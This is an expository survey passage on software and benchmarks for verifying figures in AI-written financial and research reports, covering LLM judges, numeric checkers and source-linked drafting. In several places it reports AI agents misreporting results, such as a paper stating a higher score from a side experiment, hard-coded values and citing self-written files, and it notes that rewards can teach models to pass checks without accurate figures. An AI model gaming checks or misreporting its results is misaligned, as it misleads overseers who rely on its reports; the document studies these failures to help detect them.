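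Cheng and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that people found 68 of these responses unsupported, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 while GPT-5 passed 22. Of the 252 responses that people accepted, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 42 and GPT-5 failed 69. These were the two best of thirteen combinations of judge and instructions, by the measure used to choose them.

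The two kinds of mistake partly offset each other. On this test set, the judges' average pass rate is about 70%, compared with 79% for the human raters. That average may be good enough to rank models, but the individual verdicts are unreliable. Someone who used one of these judges to screen drafts would let through between a third and a half of the bad ones.

### Long research reports

Two benchmarks published in 2026 break up the long, heavily cited reports that commercial AI tools write from web searches. DeepTRACE uses a language model to judge each statement, and DeepFact scores each claim against audited expert labels. This gives more detail than one verdict per report, and one wrong claim doesn't affect the scores of the others. But according to Zhu and colleagues' comparison, neither benchmark specifically checks a number's entity, period or unit. "Revenue for 2025 was $48.2 million"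 is already a single claim, so splitting the report further wouldn't help a judge that overlooked the year.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of research papers written by AI agents, provides better evidence about numbers. The source for each paper is the set of files the agent produced while running experiments. Nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems and wrote up the results. A judge model audited all 135 papers for integrity, and only 21 passed.

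One verdict per paper doesn't show what went wrong, and people tended to assume that the agents had invented their results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined the separate criteria behind the verdicts. The papers mostly failed because the write-up didn't match the work, and rarely because of signs of cheating such as values typed directly into the code. The team also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. They found that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed, meaning that they were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

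Misattributed numbers are hard to catch automatically. Searching the files for the digits accepted between 87% and 95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave a language model the same evidence as a rule-based checker they had built. The model confirmed more of the sound numbers than the checker did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Experiment logs may be harder to judge than annual reports because the same value can occur in many places, though a table with several years and business units presents a similar problem.

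Pass rates also depend on the judge. When the team regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model, running in different software, the new judge ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Pass rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if the benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing.

### Final answers in financial benchmarks

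Financial benchmarks avoid some of these problems by asking questions with known answers. SEC-QA accepts a value within 1% of the reference answer, so nobody has to judge whether a passage supports it. This check works surprisingly well on misattributed figures. Among the right-number, wrong-account errors in the *NumTrace* test, 374 had a numerical reference answer, and the check would have rejected 337 (90%) of those.

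Final-answer scoring checks only the figures somebody asked for. Suppose a response is asked how fast the company's revenue grew in 2025, and it correctly says 12.2%, then adds that the company had 280 staff at the end of that year. The response would get full marks whether or not the staff number was right. Almost all the figures in a drafted report are like the staff number. Nobody asked for them individually, and no reference answers exist for them.

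Some benchmarks from 2026 look more closely at what a number means. Fin-RATE tests answers about company filings, while FinFIRST tests agents that search for financial information and BigFinanceBench tests agents that do financial research. The last two use rubrics, which are lists of points that an expert expects in a good answer. Zhu and colleagues compared all three with their own test:

| Benchmark | Unit that gets a verdict | Basis for the verdict | Parts of the binding it covers |
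|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-RATE | whole answer | answers from a language model and people | entity, period, unit |
| FinFIRST | rubric item | expert rubric | entity, period, unit, definition of the quantity |
| BigFinanceBench | rubric item | expert rubric | entity, period, quantity |
| NumTrace | each number | written rules | entity, quantity, period, unit, scope |

Benchmarks with similar entries in the last column still differ. FinFIRST states the entity, period, definition and unit in every prompt, so it tests whether an agent can follow a precise request. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an annual report rarely specifies these, so the assistant has to work them out itself. A good FinFIRST score is therefore most relevant to drafts that start from a detailed specification.

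BigFinanceBench grades how an agent derived its answer, which makes it the more useful of the two for computed figures. Its row doesn't include unit, but a thousandfold error should still be obvious to a grader who compares the value with the rubric. Fin-RATE's error types include entity and period mismatches, so its results can at least indicate why an answer failed.

None of the three scores a number's meaning separately from its value. An agent that picks the wrong row therefore gets the same mark as one that swaps two digits, although the first needs a better way to choose rows and the second a better way to copy digits. VeriFin and FinGround, two systems for checking financial claims, also compare several parts of a binding and then combine the results into one label.

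This comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, who have an interest in making their benchmark look new. They say they checked every entry against the original papers, and they readily credit others, noting for instance that Fin-RATE and BigFinanceBench already locate the stage at which an error occurs. The gap they identify is also narrow. Benchmark designers have clearly recognised that these details matter, but a buyer who reads only the headline score still can't tell how many of the numbers in an answer had the correct entity, period and unit.

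## Can software check each figure in a finished draft?

Software can check many of the figures in a finished draft against the source, but it is better at confirming sound figures than at finding wrong ones. In a test on research papers written by AI agents, a program confirmed about a quarter of the figures and was usually right about those, but most of the figures it couldn't confirm were also sound. Checking works better on company filings with XBRL tags, because the software can look up what each number refers to. A checker needs only the draft and its source, unlike systems that attach sources during writing.

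### The steps of a check

A checker first extracts the figures from the draft, but many numbers in a document aren't claims about the source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers their program had extracted from AI-written papers, and 45 were settings, such as a chosen threshold, or extraction mistakes. The program skips whole numbers, since most are counts, indices or years. That rule would also have skipped GPT-6 Astra's answer of 256 shares for the Point72 group.

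*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, in which two models from different companies independently read a paper and list its numerical statements. Fixed code then checks the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total. These checks need no source document because they test only whether the paper's numbers are consistent with each other.

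Next, the software converts units and applies a rule for rounding. Some systems allow a difference of 1%, including the research system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) and the report-writing test in *MM-ReportBench* (2026). If the source gives revenue of $54.1 million, that rule accepts a wrong figure of $54.6 million. It also rejects a growth rate correctly rounded from 12.24% to 12%. A tolerance of half a unit in the draft's last digit gets both cases right.

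The software then searches the source for places the figure might have come from, using either the digits or the description. If a draft wrongly states "revenue of $48.2 million in 2025", a search for 48.2 finds the revenue row and seems to confirm the figure, unless a later step detects that the column is for 2024. A search for "revenue, 2025" finds 54.1 and reveals the conflict right away.

The checker tests value and binding at each candidate place. A computed figure may not be printed anywhere, so the software has to work out the formula and find the inputs. Rerunning the assistant's calculation isn't enough. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say how significant one segment of the machinery maker Caterpillar was. The agent divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The right denominator was the revenue of all reportable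 segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both denominators, and repeating its division would have given the same wrong answer.

*MM-ReportBench* has three models write separate database queries to recompute each figure from the source tables, and accepts the figure if at least two of them agree. This protects against a mistake by one model, but not against two models making the same mistake, such as both using total company revenue when the draft refers to a different revenue figure.

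Finally, the checker returns a verdict. "Contradicted" should mean that the software found the right place in the source and a different number there. If it couldn't find the right place, the verdict should be "unresolved". For the revenue table, the results would be:

| Wording in the draft | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "revenue of $54.1 million in 2025" | 54.1 in the revenue row for 2025 | supported |
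| "revenue rose 12.2%" | no printed match; 5.9 / 48.2 gives 12.2% | supported |
| "revenue of $48.2 million in 2025" | 54.1 in the revenue row for 2025 | contradicted |
| "revenue rose 10.9%" | no printed match; 5.9 / 48.2 gives 12.2% | contradicted |
| "ahead of the market's 9% growth" | nothing about the market | unresolved |

### A checker for papers written by AI agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built their checker to work with the thousands of numbers in the logs and result files from an AI agent's experiments, which are a harder kind of source than the revenue table. They tested it on the labelled figures from 18 agent-written papers.

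Of the 256 labelled numbers, 211 were real claims and the rest were settings or extraction mistakes. The labellers could trace 158 of the claims to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 weren't in the files at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported claims (89%) were misattributed. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the checker had certified, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

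Some of the misattributions would badly mislead a reader. In one paper, the 0.9992 score listed for the proposed method came from the baseline run that the method was supposed to beat. Another paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. That match could easily be a coincidence, so a few of the "misattributed" numbers may have no source. The six missing numbers aren't necessarily invented, because some came from earlier literature and others seem to have been calculated during writing and never saved.

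Searching for the value alone was almost useless. It accepted all 158 traceable claims, but also 50 of the 53 untraceable ones. The files contained so many numbers that the search found a match for 88% of the values the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

The checker therefore compares the words around a figure in the paper with the words attached to each matching number in the files. Let *C* be the set of words around the figure, and let *E* be the set of words in the file entry's labels and file name. The context score is

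|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The top of the fraction is the number of words the two sets share. The bottom grows with the total number of different words, so an entry with a long, general description doesn't score well just by containing many words.

Suppose the revenue table is in a file called "income", and the draft's words are "revenue" and "2025". The entry for 54.1 has three words, "income", "revenue" and "2025", and shares two of them with the draft, so the score is 2 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.82. Real sentences contain more words and score lower, but the checker requires only 0.12.

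A figure can score high by chance if the file contains many similar numbers, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys. It makes them by raising or lowering the figure by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last digit. For 54.1, the decoys run from 53.1 to 55.1. The checker certifies the figure only if it scores higher than every decoy.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38 and beat all its decoys, so the checker certified it. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11. The checker left that figure uncertified, and the labellers agreed that it was misattributed.

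The method can certify a figure from the wrong year, because the score rises with shared words but doesn't require the year to match. For "revenue of $48.2 million in 2025", the 2024 entry shares one word out of four with the draft and scores about 0.35. None of the decoys is in the table, so by these rules the checker would certify the 2024 figure. The method should work better where labels differ a lot than where two columns differ only by year.

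### How well the checker did

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each figure and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to label the same claims. On all 211 claims, the three methods did as follows:

| Method | Traceable claims accepted (of 158) | Other claims accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
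| Claude Opus 5.5 | 150 | 19 |

The checker was right about 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%), with a plausible range of 84% to 97%. The researchers had fixed its thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned them to the answers. But it certified only 23% of all claims and about a third of the traceable ones, after correcting for the extra certified claims in the sample.

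Claude rejected very few sound figures but accepted nearly three times as many bad ones, all misattributed. The two methods worked best together. Of the 129 claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Claude was right 80% of the time when it accepted a claim that the checker had not certified.

The checker separated traceable claims from misattributed ones mainly by their context score. Without the decoy test, it would have certified 103 claims instead of 85, and 92% of them would still have been traceable. The decoy test helped catch numbers that don't appear in the right place at all, cutting the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. Invented numbers were rare in these papers, so an organisation worried mainly about misattribution could reasonably drop the test and confirm more figures.

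The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the research team labelled 48 claims separately and agreed on 45. However, when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the first labels, five changed, all towards misattribution. Some figures counted as traceable may therefore be misattributed, which would make the checker's true accuracy a little lower than 92%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 14,577 figures from 99 papers. It certified 76% and 63% of the figures from two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% of those from the other seven agents. For the agent running Claude Opus 5.5, it certified 14%, even though the benchmark's official judge had given that agent high marks for integrity. The judge applied only two or three tests of numerical traceability to each paper. It may have checked the headline numbers, which were right, while much of the rest was harder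 to trace. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of that agent's figures to test it.

### Checking answers about company filings

Financial documents have more regular structure than experiment logs, and two systems from 2026 use it in different ways.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, because a stated number, a comparison and a calculation need different tests. For a stated number, the system extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a matching table cell. For a computed figure, it picks from 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from the table and recalculates. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

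Three financial experts labelled the claims in 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, two older models. FinGround found 90.2% of the wrong claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were wrong. On 200 computed figures from these answers, it caught every error, while a general-purpose checker caught 57% of them. The two systems differ in several ways, so recalculation may not explain the whole gap.

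Small errors were much harder to catch. In a test of 50 claims with wrong values within 5% of the true ones, FinGround caught only 71.4%, even though it had the source to check against. This is probably because a small language model gives the final verdict on stated numbers and accepts a close but wrong value as a paraphrase. A strict numerical threshold caught 89% of these errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

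FinGround also rewrites claims that fail, which can create new errors. In a sample of 300 rewritten claims, 4.1% contained a new error. For example, the system wrote that a profit margin had improved by 1.2 percentage points when the correct figure, calculated from the filing, was 1.1. A correction suggested by software needs the same check as the original figure.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, limit the language model to interpreting the question and the filing. Asked for Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, VeriFin works in four steps:

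1. A language model proposes what the question is asking for: the metric, period, unit, inputs and formula.
2. The software looks up each input in the filing's XBRL tags. Research and development is $34,550 million, and selling, general and administrative expenses are $27,601 million.
3. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a library of standard definitions, and never from the answer it is checking. Apple's filing declares which items make up the total.
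4. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of equations can all hold, compares the total of $62,151 million with the answer.

VeriFin abstains if it can't establish the inputs or formula. It allows a difference of half a unit in the filing's last digit, here half a million dollars. A draft that correctly rounded the total to $62.2 billion would fail, so anyone adapting the method to ordinary reports would need a looser rule.

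Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it accepted none of the answers known to be wrong. A language model used as a judge did much worse on some combinations of model and question set. When the open model Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions about tagged filings, the judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and 304 right ones. The gap was small when a stronger model, GPT-5.5, answered the same questions, with the judge accepting only one wrong answer.

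The perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks because Hall and colleagues built those 600 questions from the same declared sums that VeriFin uses for checking. On questions from a more varied set of financial reports, VeriFin abstained in 20% to 38% of cases. Each question also asked for one particular number, whereas a sentence in a draft may leave out the year or the company.

VeriFin also makes binding errors. In one case it rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 because it compared the answer with data for fiscal 2026. Tags give the software reliable numbers to look up, but it still has to work out which ones the sentence refers to.

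Guan and colleagues extended VeriFin's approach. On the tagged-filing questions, their system accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions. They also tested it on harder material, 357 multi-step financial analyses by AI agents, of which 190 were wrong. It accepted 90 analyses, including 21 wrong ones, and rejected 65 correct ones. A language model acting as judge accepted 120 wrong analyses, though it didn't have access to all the filing tables that the system did.

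Recalculation alone would have caught almost none of these errors. A language model sorted the 190 wrong analyses by main cause and attributed only two to arithmetic, signs or broken accounting identities, and 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, but it fits the *NumTrace* finding that agents usually get the digits right but the binding wrong.

Models used as checkers can accept wrong claims or reject correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted too many misattributed research results, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which Guan and colleagues used as a judge, rejected 247 correct answers about tagged filings. A team using a model as a checker would have to measure both kinds of error on its own documents.

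### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker left 126 claims uncertified, but 80 of them were traceable. In a sample of 37 sound figures, the checker missed them for reasons unrelated to whether they were right. It ranked another entry above the right one in 18 cases. In 13, the score was too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and their descriptions ran together. In the other 6, neighbouring numbers in a dense table matched equally well.

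Even an outright rejection can be weak evidence, depending on how many of the figures are wrong to begin with. VeriFin's results for two models on the same 600 questions show this clearly:

| VeriFin's decision | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, answer right | 74 | 560 |
| Accepted, answer wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected, answer right | 50 | 37 |
| Rejected, answer wrong | 460 | 3 |
| Abstained | 16 | 0 |
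| Share of rejections that were justified | 90% | 8% |

VeriFin caught all three of GPT-5.5's mistakes, but more than nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms. This was because GPT-5.5 made so few errors that even a modest number of false alarms outnumbered them, not because the checker had become worse.

The same applies to precision, the share of accepted figures that are sound. Let *s* be the share of all figures in a draft that are sound. Let *a* be the share of sound figures that the checker accepts, and *b* the share of unsound figures that it accepts. Then

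precision = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

In the labelled sample of agent-written papers, the checker accepted 78 of 158 sound claims (*a* ≈ 0.49) and 7 of 53 unsound ones (*b* ≈ 0.13). If those rates stayed the same in other drafts, the results would be:

| Sound figures in the draft | Certified figures that are sound | Uncertified figures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 63% |
| 75% (as in the sample) | 92% | 36% |
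| 99% | 99.7% | 1.7% |

The precision in the last row is very high, but accepting every figure unchecked would already give 99%. Published precision scores need the same comparison. On one set of questions about tables and text, Guan and colleagues' system had a precision of 92.1%, while accepting every answer would have given 90.9%.

So a checker's precision on one set of documents doesn't carry over to another set with a different error rate. The values of *a* and *b* are more useful, though they also change when the documents get harder. For a draft from a strong model, a checker mainly lets people spend less time on the figures it confirms. Most of the figures it flags will still be fine.

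### Testing whether a cited passage is enough

Many assistants can name the passage an answer came from, and software can test that link too. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose giving the model only the cited passage and asking the same question again. If the answer is equivalent to the one it gave from the whole document, the passage counts as verifiable provenance. If an assistant says that revenue grew 12.2% but cites only the 2025 figure, the citation should fail, because nobody can work out a growth rate from one year's revenue.

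Lin and colleagues asked three models to point to the sentences behind their answers, using 500 question-document pairs from each of five collections. They write that roughly half of the passages failed the test, but their results show somewhat lower average failure rates of 26% for GPT-4o, 35% for GPT-4o mini and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are old, and current ones may do better.

Their software, BLIP, finds a passage that does pass. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In its simplest form, it adds blocks until the model reproduces the answer, then removes sentences as long as the model still gives that answer. On three of the collections, the resulting passages averaged about 3% to 8% of the document, and finding them cost little more than asking the original question. On questions about tables where the right rows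 were known, BLIP picked out exactly those rows at least 96% of the time.

A passage can pass the test without supporting the answer. In one case, the question was when a scientific paper had appeared. A passage from that paper's reference list reproduced the right year, but the year belonged to a different paper. Computed figures can cause the same problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a passage containing only the number 3 could reproduce the average.

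The test also doesn't check whether the original answer is correct. If a model misreads the revenue table and gives $48.2 million for 2025, a shorter passage that leads it to the same mistake will pass. A reader who sees the passage has a good chance of noticing that the figure is for the wrong year, if the column heading is still there.

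## Can a draft be generated so that every figure carries its source?

An assistant can write a draft in which nearly every figure carries a link to its source. If the source is a table or database, a program can also rule out miscopying by inserting the numbers itself. Neither measure ensures that the sentence around the number is true.

Software that checks a finished draft has to work out where each figure came from. Much of that work is unnecessary if the assistant identifies each source number as it writes. The designs below differ mainly in who writes the digits and what the software compares them with.

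### Field names in place of numbers

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, describe a method called SymGen, in which the model doesn't have to type the digits. It needs the source as a set of fields, each with a name and a value. The revenue table would become `revenue.2024` = 48.2 and `revenue.2025` = 54.1. The model sees the names and values, and writes a field name or a formula in curly brackets where a number should go:

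`Revenue rose {(revenue.2025 − revenue.2024) / revenue.2024} to ${revenue.2025} million in 2025.`

A program then looks up the fields, does the division, formats the result as a percentage and prints "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025." Because the program keeps the references, a reader can hover over 54.1 to see which field it came from, and can inspect the formula for 12.2%. In user tests, people checked summaries with such links about 20% faster but were no better at spotting errors.

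If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", which is much safer than a plausible wrong number because the error is visible. In tests on short biographies and basketball reports, at most 4% of the texts contained a failed reference.

In an early test on 20 basketball games, three of the researchers judged that 99.8% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 99.5% of those from GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, pointed to the field that the sentence was about. When the researchers instead added links afterwards, by searching the finished text for each field's value, only 35.4% of the links were right for GPT-3.5 and 46.1% for GPT-4, because the same small numbers appear many times in a game's statistics.

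That result comes from clean, labelled data, and it covers only the numbers the model wrote as references. A model can still type a number as ordinary text, so a program should flag any digits outside the brackets.

Writing in this form also made the weaker model's answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose but only 21 with references. GPT-4 gave 30 in ordinary prose and 28 with references. Current models probably handle the format better.

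### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers lets the model type the number, then has a separate program check it. Each number from the database arrives as a record with an identifier, an indicator (what the number measures), an entity, a time, a value, a unit and details such as the dataset version. The model writes the number inside a tag that gives the record's identifier. The separate program, called the verifier, converts the number to the record's unit and compares the two under whichever of these rules the application allows:

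- **Exact:** the two values must be equal.
- **Rounded:** they must be equal after the verifier rounds both to a set number of decimal places.
- **Alias:** they must be equal after the verifier multiplies the draft's number by an approved scale factor, such as a thousand.
- **Tolerance:** they may differ slightly if the text includes a word such as "about".

The tolerance rule accepts any figure within *m* of a record's value *v*, where *m* is the larger of a fixed amount and a fixed percentage of *v*. If those are 0.5 and 1%, *m* is 0.541 for a record of 54.1, so the rule accepts "about $54 million".

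A figure that passes the check has a mark, and the reader can hover over it to see the record. A figure that fails stays in the text with a warning. A number the model didn't tag has no mark, so the reader knows nobody has checked it. The verifier adds the marks when the page is displayed, so a model can't fake one by typing a tick.

The rounding rule can accept a wrong figure because it rounds both the draft's value and the source's. With rounding to whole numbers, a draft that gives the Philippines' growth as 6.4% would pass against the official 5.7%, since both round to 6. Rounding only the source's value would fix this, as the draft would then have to say 6.

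The exact rule has the opposite problem of rejecting correctly rounded figures. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database held the growth rate as 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the verifier flagged it with a warning. Almost any readable version of the number would fail under that rule.

The verifier also doesn't check the words outside the tag. If the model tags 54.1 correctly and then writes "billion" after it, the number can still pass. The record contains the year and the company, but the verifier doesn't compare them with the sentence, so "Revenue of $48.2 million in 2025" would get a verified mark if the tag pointed to the 2024 record.

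Solatorio leaves computed figures to future work, so the 12.2% growth rate would have no mark unless the database supplied it as its own record. The share of numbers checked also depends on how reliably the model tags them, and Solatorio reports no measured rate for that.

### Naming one place in the source

Proof-Carrying Numbers compares a figure with one named record, which is a much stronger test than searching the whole source for the same digits. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system for researching trading strategies. The model must state which simulated trading run each number came from, and the software looks for the number only in that run.

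Wu and colleagues tested a check of each value against its declared run, using 24 prepared claims about two runs. Eight claims were correct, eight gave a value from the other run, and eight gave a value found in neither. The check accepted the eight correct claims and rejected the other sixteen. A search through both runs together accepted all eight values from the wrong run. The test is too small and artificial to give an error rate, but it shows that the check works as intended.

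For computed figures, the model states the formula, and the software confirms the result and looks for evidence for each input. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as evidence from the trading software. Otherwise, a model could write a number into a file and then cite the file.

This strictness limits what the system releases. In four trials with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the saved results were all correct, but the system released only one answer in full. It removed unsupported figures from two answers and declined to confirm correct results in the fourth. It also missed a unit error in both reports on option prices, which gave the right digits for a daily rate of change but labeled it as annual.

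### Tags that point to a line of a log

Some sources aren't organized into neat fields. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system from Google that runs experiments and writes papers about them. As the writing model drafts a paper, it cites a line of the experiment log for each sentence that contains a number. Software then extracts the number and compares it with the cited line. If the check fails, a model rewrites the sentence to match the evidence or removes the claim.

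In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed (98.1%). Meng and colleagues inspected the 12 failures and found at most two to four real mismatches. In one false alarm, the software compared a graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory with an unrelated log line.

The pass rate can overstate accuracy because the check accepts any number within 5% of the one in the log. It would accept 5.9 for 5.7, a difference of 3.5%. It could also accept the miscopied revenue figure, since 51.4 is 4.99% below 54.1. The software also accepts a match up to three lines above or below the cited one. If the log gave revenue for 2024 and 2025 on neighbouring lines, a tag on the 2025 line could support 48.2. The inspection covered only the failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 627 numbers that passed were wrong.

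A paper's main score gets a stricter check, because it has to match the score of the best run. A paper by another AI research system, AI Scientist-v2, reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with the paper had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a side experiment on a different version of the program. A tag pointing to the correct log line for 25.39 would not have revealed this error.

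ScientistOne removes the tags from the final paper. Anyone who copies the design for business reports should store the tags, because reviewers will need the links later.

### Recording filters and calculations

A link to a single number isn't enough when the number depends on a series of choices about the data. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.30% of users abandon their sessions between putting an item in the cart and starting to pay. A manager who reads this can't tell whether the percentage is of all visitors or only of those who had put something in the cart.

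Their system stores the answer in a reference table, which the assistant builds by calling software tools that filter and count the data. Each cell holds the steps as well as the results. Here the steps are to select visits from mobile devices, narrow those to South Africa, and count how many visitors reached each stage of a purchase. The results show that 67.3% added an item to the cart and 36% started to pay.

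The chatbot puts its figure inside a citation tag, which can hold one cell value or a calculation that uses several. For the 31.30%, the tag subtracts the second percentage from the first. A reader who hovers over the figure sees the filters, both percentages and the subtraction.

The panel shows that the 31.30% is a share of all South African mobile visitors. Of those who had put something in the cart, about 47% left before paying (31.3 / 67.3). Both numbers are correct, but a manager deciding whether to redesign the payment page might react to them differently. In a company report, the same kind of record would show whether a revenue total left out a subsidiary.

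The model still types the 31.30% itself. Law and colleagues describe no automatic check that the typed number matches the result of the tag's calculation, though one would be easy to add because the panel already displays that result. They also built a fact-checking version, in which an AI agent compares finished statements with the data and marks conflicts in red. Readers in their experiment rated the wrong statements as less accurate when they saw these marks, but a language model still generates the marks.

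The designs therefore give quite different guarantees:

| Design | Who writes the digits | What the software guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SymGen | program | a referenced figure equals the stored value of the named field, or the result of the stated formula |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | model | a figure marked as verified matches the named record under the chosen rule |
| Vibe-Trading | model | a figure that passes matches the declared run or formula |
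| ScientistOne | model | a number within 5% of the figure appears on or near the cited log line |
| Reference table | model | the recorded steps produced the stored results, but the typed figure may differ |

### A correct number in a false sentence

SymGen's guarantee is the strongest of these for copying, but it covers only the value. The model chooses the field, the formula and all the words around them. The errors below would all get through:

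| The model writes | The reader sees | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `revenue of ${revenue.2024} million in 2025` | revenue of $48.2 million in 2025 | wrong field |
| `revenue rose {(revenue.2025 − revenue.2024) / revenue.2025}` | revenue rose 10.9% | wrong base |
| `revenue of ${revenue.2025} billion` | revenue of $54.1 billion | wrong unit |
| `revenue fell {(revenue.2025 − revenue.2024) / revenue.2024}` | revenue fell 12.2% | wrong direction |

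Reversed directions were common in reports on clinical trials. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, compared several ways of writing such reports from results that someone had already worked out. In one method, the model picked the values for a template and a program wrote them out. Of the 119 reports that stated a clear direction, 17 (14.3%) got it backwards. When the model wrote freely, 14 of 117 (12.0%) did. The difference is too small to show that the template made reversals more common, but the template clearly didn't eliminate them.

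Scores based on matching text can miss this kind of error. In one of the trials, the treatment reduced a measurement, but the model reported an increase. FActScore, a widely used automatic measure of factual support, gave the report a perfect score because all its numbers appeared in the evidence.

Fan and colleagues propose a method in which software lists the permitted statements before the model starts writing. Each statement has a source, its numbers, a direction and a limit on how strong the wording may be. A program prints the numbers, names and directions, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them. None of the 116 reports with a clear direction reversed it, partly because the correct direction was already in the data and the program copied it. The test therefore doesn't show that the method can work out a direction itself.

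The list can also keep together numbers that would mislead if they appeared alone. In a brain-scan study, 10,041 connections differed between obese people and people of normal weight, but only 8 did after the analysis adjusted for body mass index. A template could report the first number accurately and still mislead readers. Fan and colleagues' program puts both numbers in one statement and allows only cautious wording.

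This takes more preparation than inserting values, because someone has to define the types of statement and the rules for each kind of report. The effort is easier to justify for a quarterly report that repeats the same measures than for a one-off memo.

A correct number can also end up under the wrong company's name. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which ordinary code computes every figure and a small language model, Mistral-7B, writes the answer. Software then checks that each number in the answer appears in the computed notes. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue had changed in the last quarter, the prototype gave revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%. The answer passed the check on the first attempt, even though the figures came from a sample file about AMD, another chip maker.

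The error arose because the program loaded the sample file whatever company the user asked about, not because the model picked the wrong row. The check didn't compare the company in the question with the company in the data, which a program could do easily if every record named its company. The program could also print the company, year and unit from the record along with the value, so that the model has fewer chances to get them wrong.

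### When the source is prose or a scanned table

SymGen and Proof-Carrying Numbers need source numbers that a program can look up, which databases and tagged company filings already provide. If the source is prose, someone has to turn "revenue grew to $54.1 million from $48.2 million" into two fields, each with a company, year and unit. For a scanned table, software must also recognise the characters and work out which row and column each number belongs to.

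An error in reading the source carries through to the draft. If the software reads 54.1 as 51.4, SymGen will print 51.4 everywhere and use it in the growth rate, and Proof-Carrying Numbers will mark it as verified even though it is wrong.

Extraction can also drop information needed to interpret a number, such as its unit. The software that Zhu and colleagues used to prepare company filings writes each ordinary table cell with its row label and column header. But it writes investment managers' holdings without a unit, so an assistant given only the extracted row can't tell whether a value is in dollars or thousands of dollars.

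The model can avoid extraction by typing the number and tagging the sentence it came from, much as ScientistOne does with log lines. This works well when each source sentence contains only one number. But the sentence about revenue contains both 54.1 and 48.2, so software that only checks whether the digits appear in the tagged sentence will accept either number for 2025.

If a team extracts fields, it needs to check them against the original document. Rajpurohit and colleagues tested this on 60 questions about company filings. They raised or lowered one number in each passage by 18% or 27%, then had Mistral-7B answer from the altered passage. Checking the answers against the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, while checking them against the original caught 77%. The check against the original passed any number that appeared there, so the errors it missed must have been other numbers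 from the same passage.

The 77% is an upper limit, because the researchers knew which original passage to use and a working system would have to find it. Storing the page and position of each number during extraction solves most of that problem, since a reviewer can then compare the field with the page image. If the 2025 revenue appears in three sentences and two growth rates, the reviewer has to check the scanned number only once, but still has to read every sentence that uses it.

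## Why do models alter figures, and can training prevent it?

Models get figures wrong mostly because they take a number from the wrong row or column, misread its unit, or use the wrong inputs in a calculation. Training has reduced these errors in small models, but only modestly. A badly designed reward can also teach a model to leave figures out or to pass the check without making the figures accurate.

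### Splitting digits and searching tables

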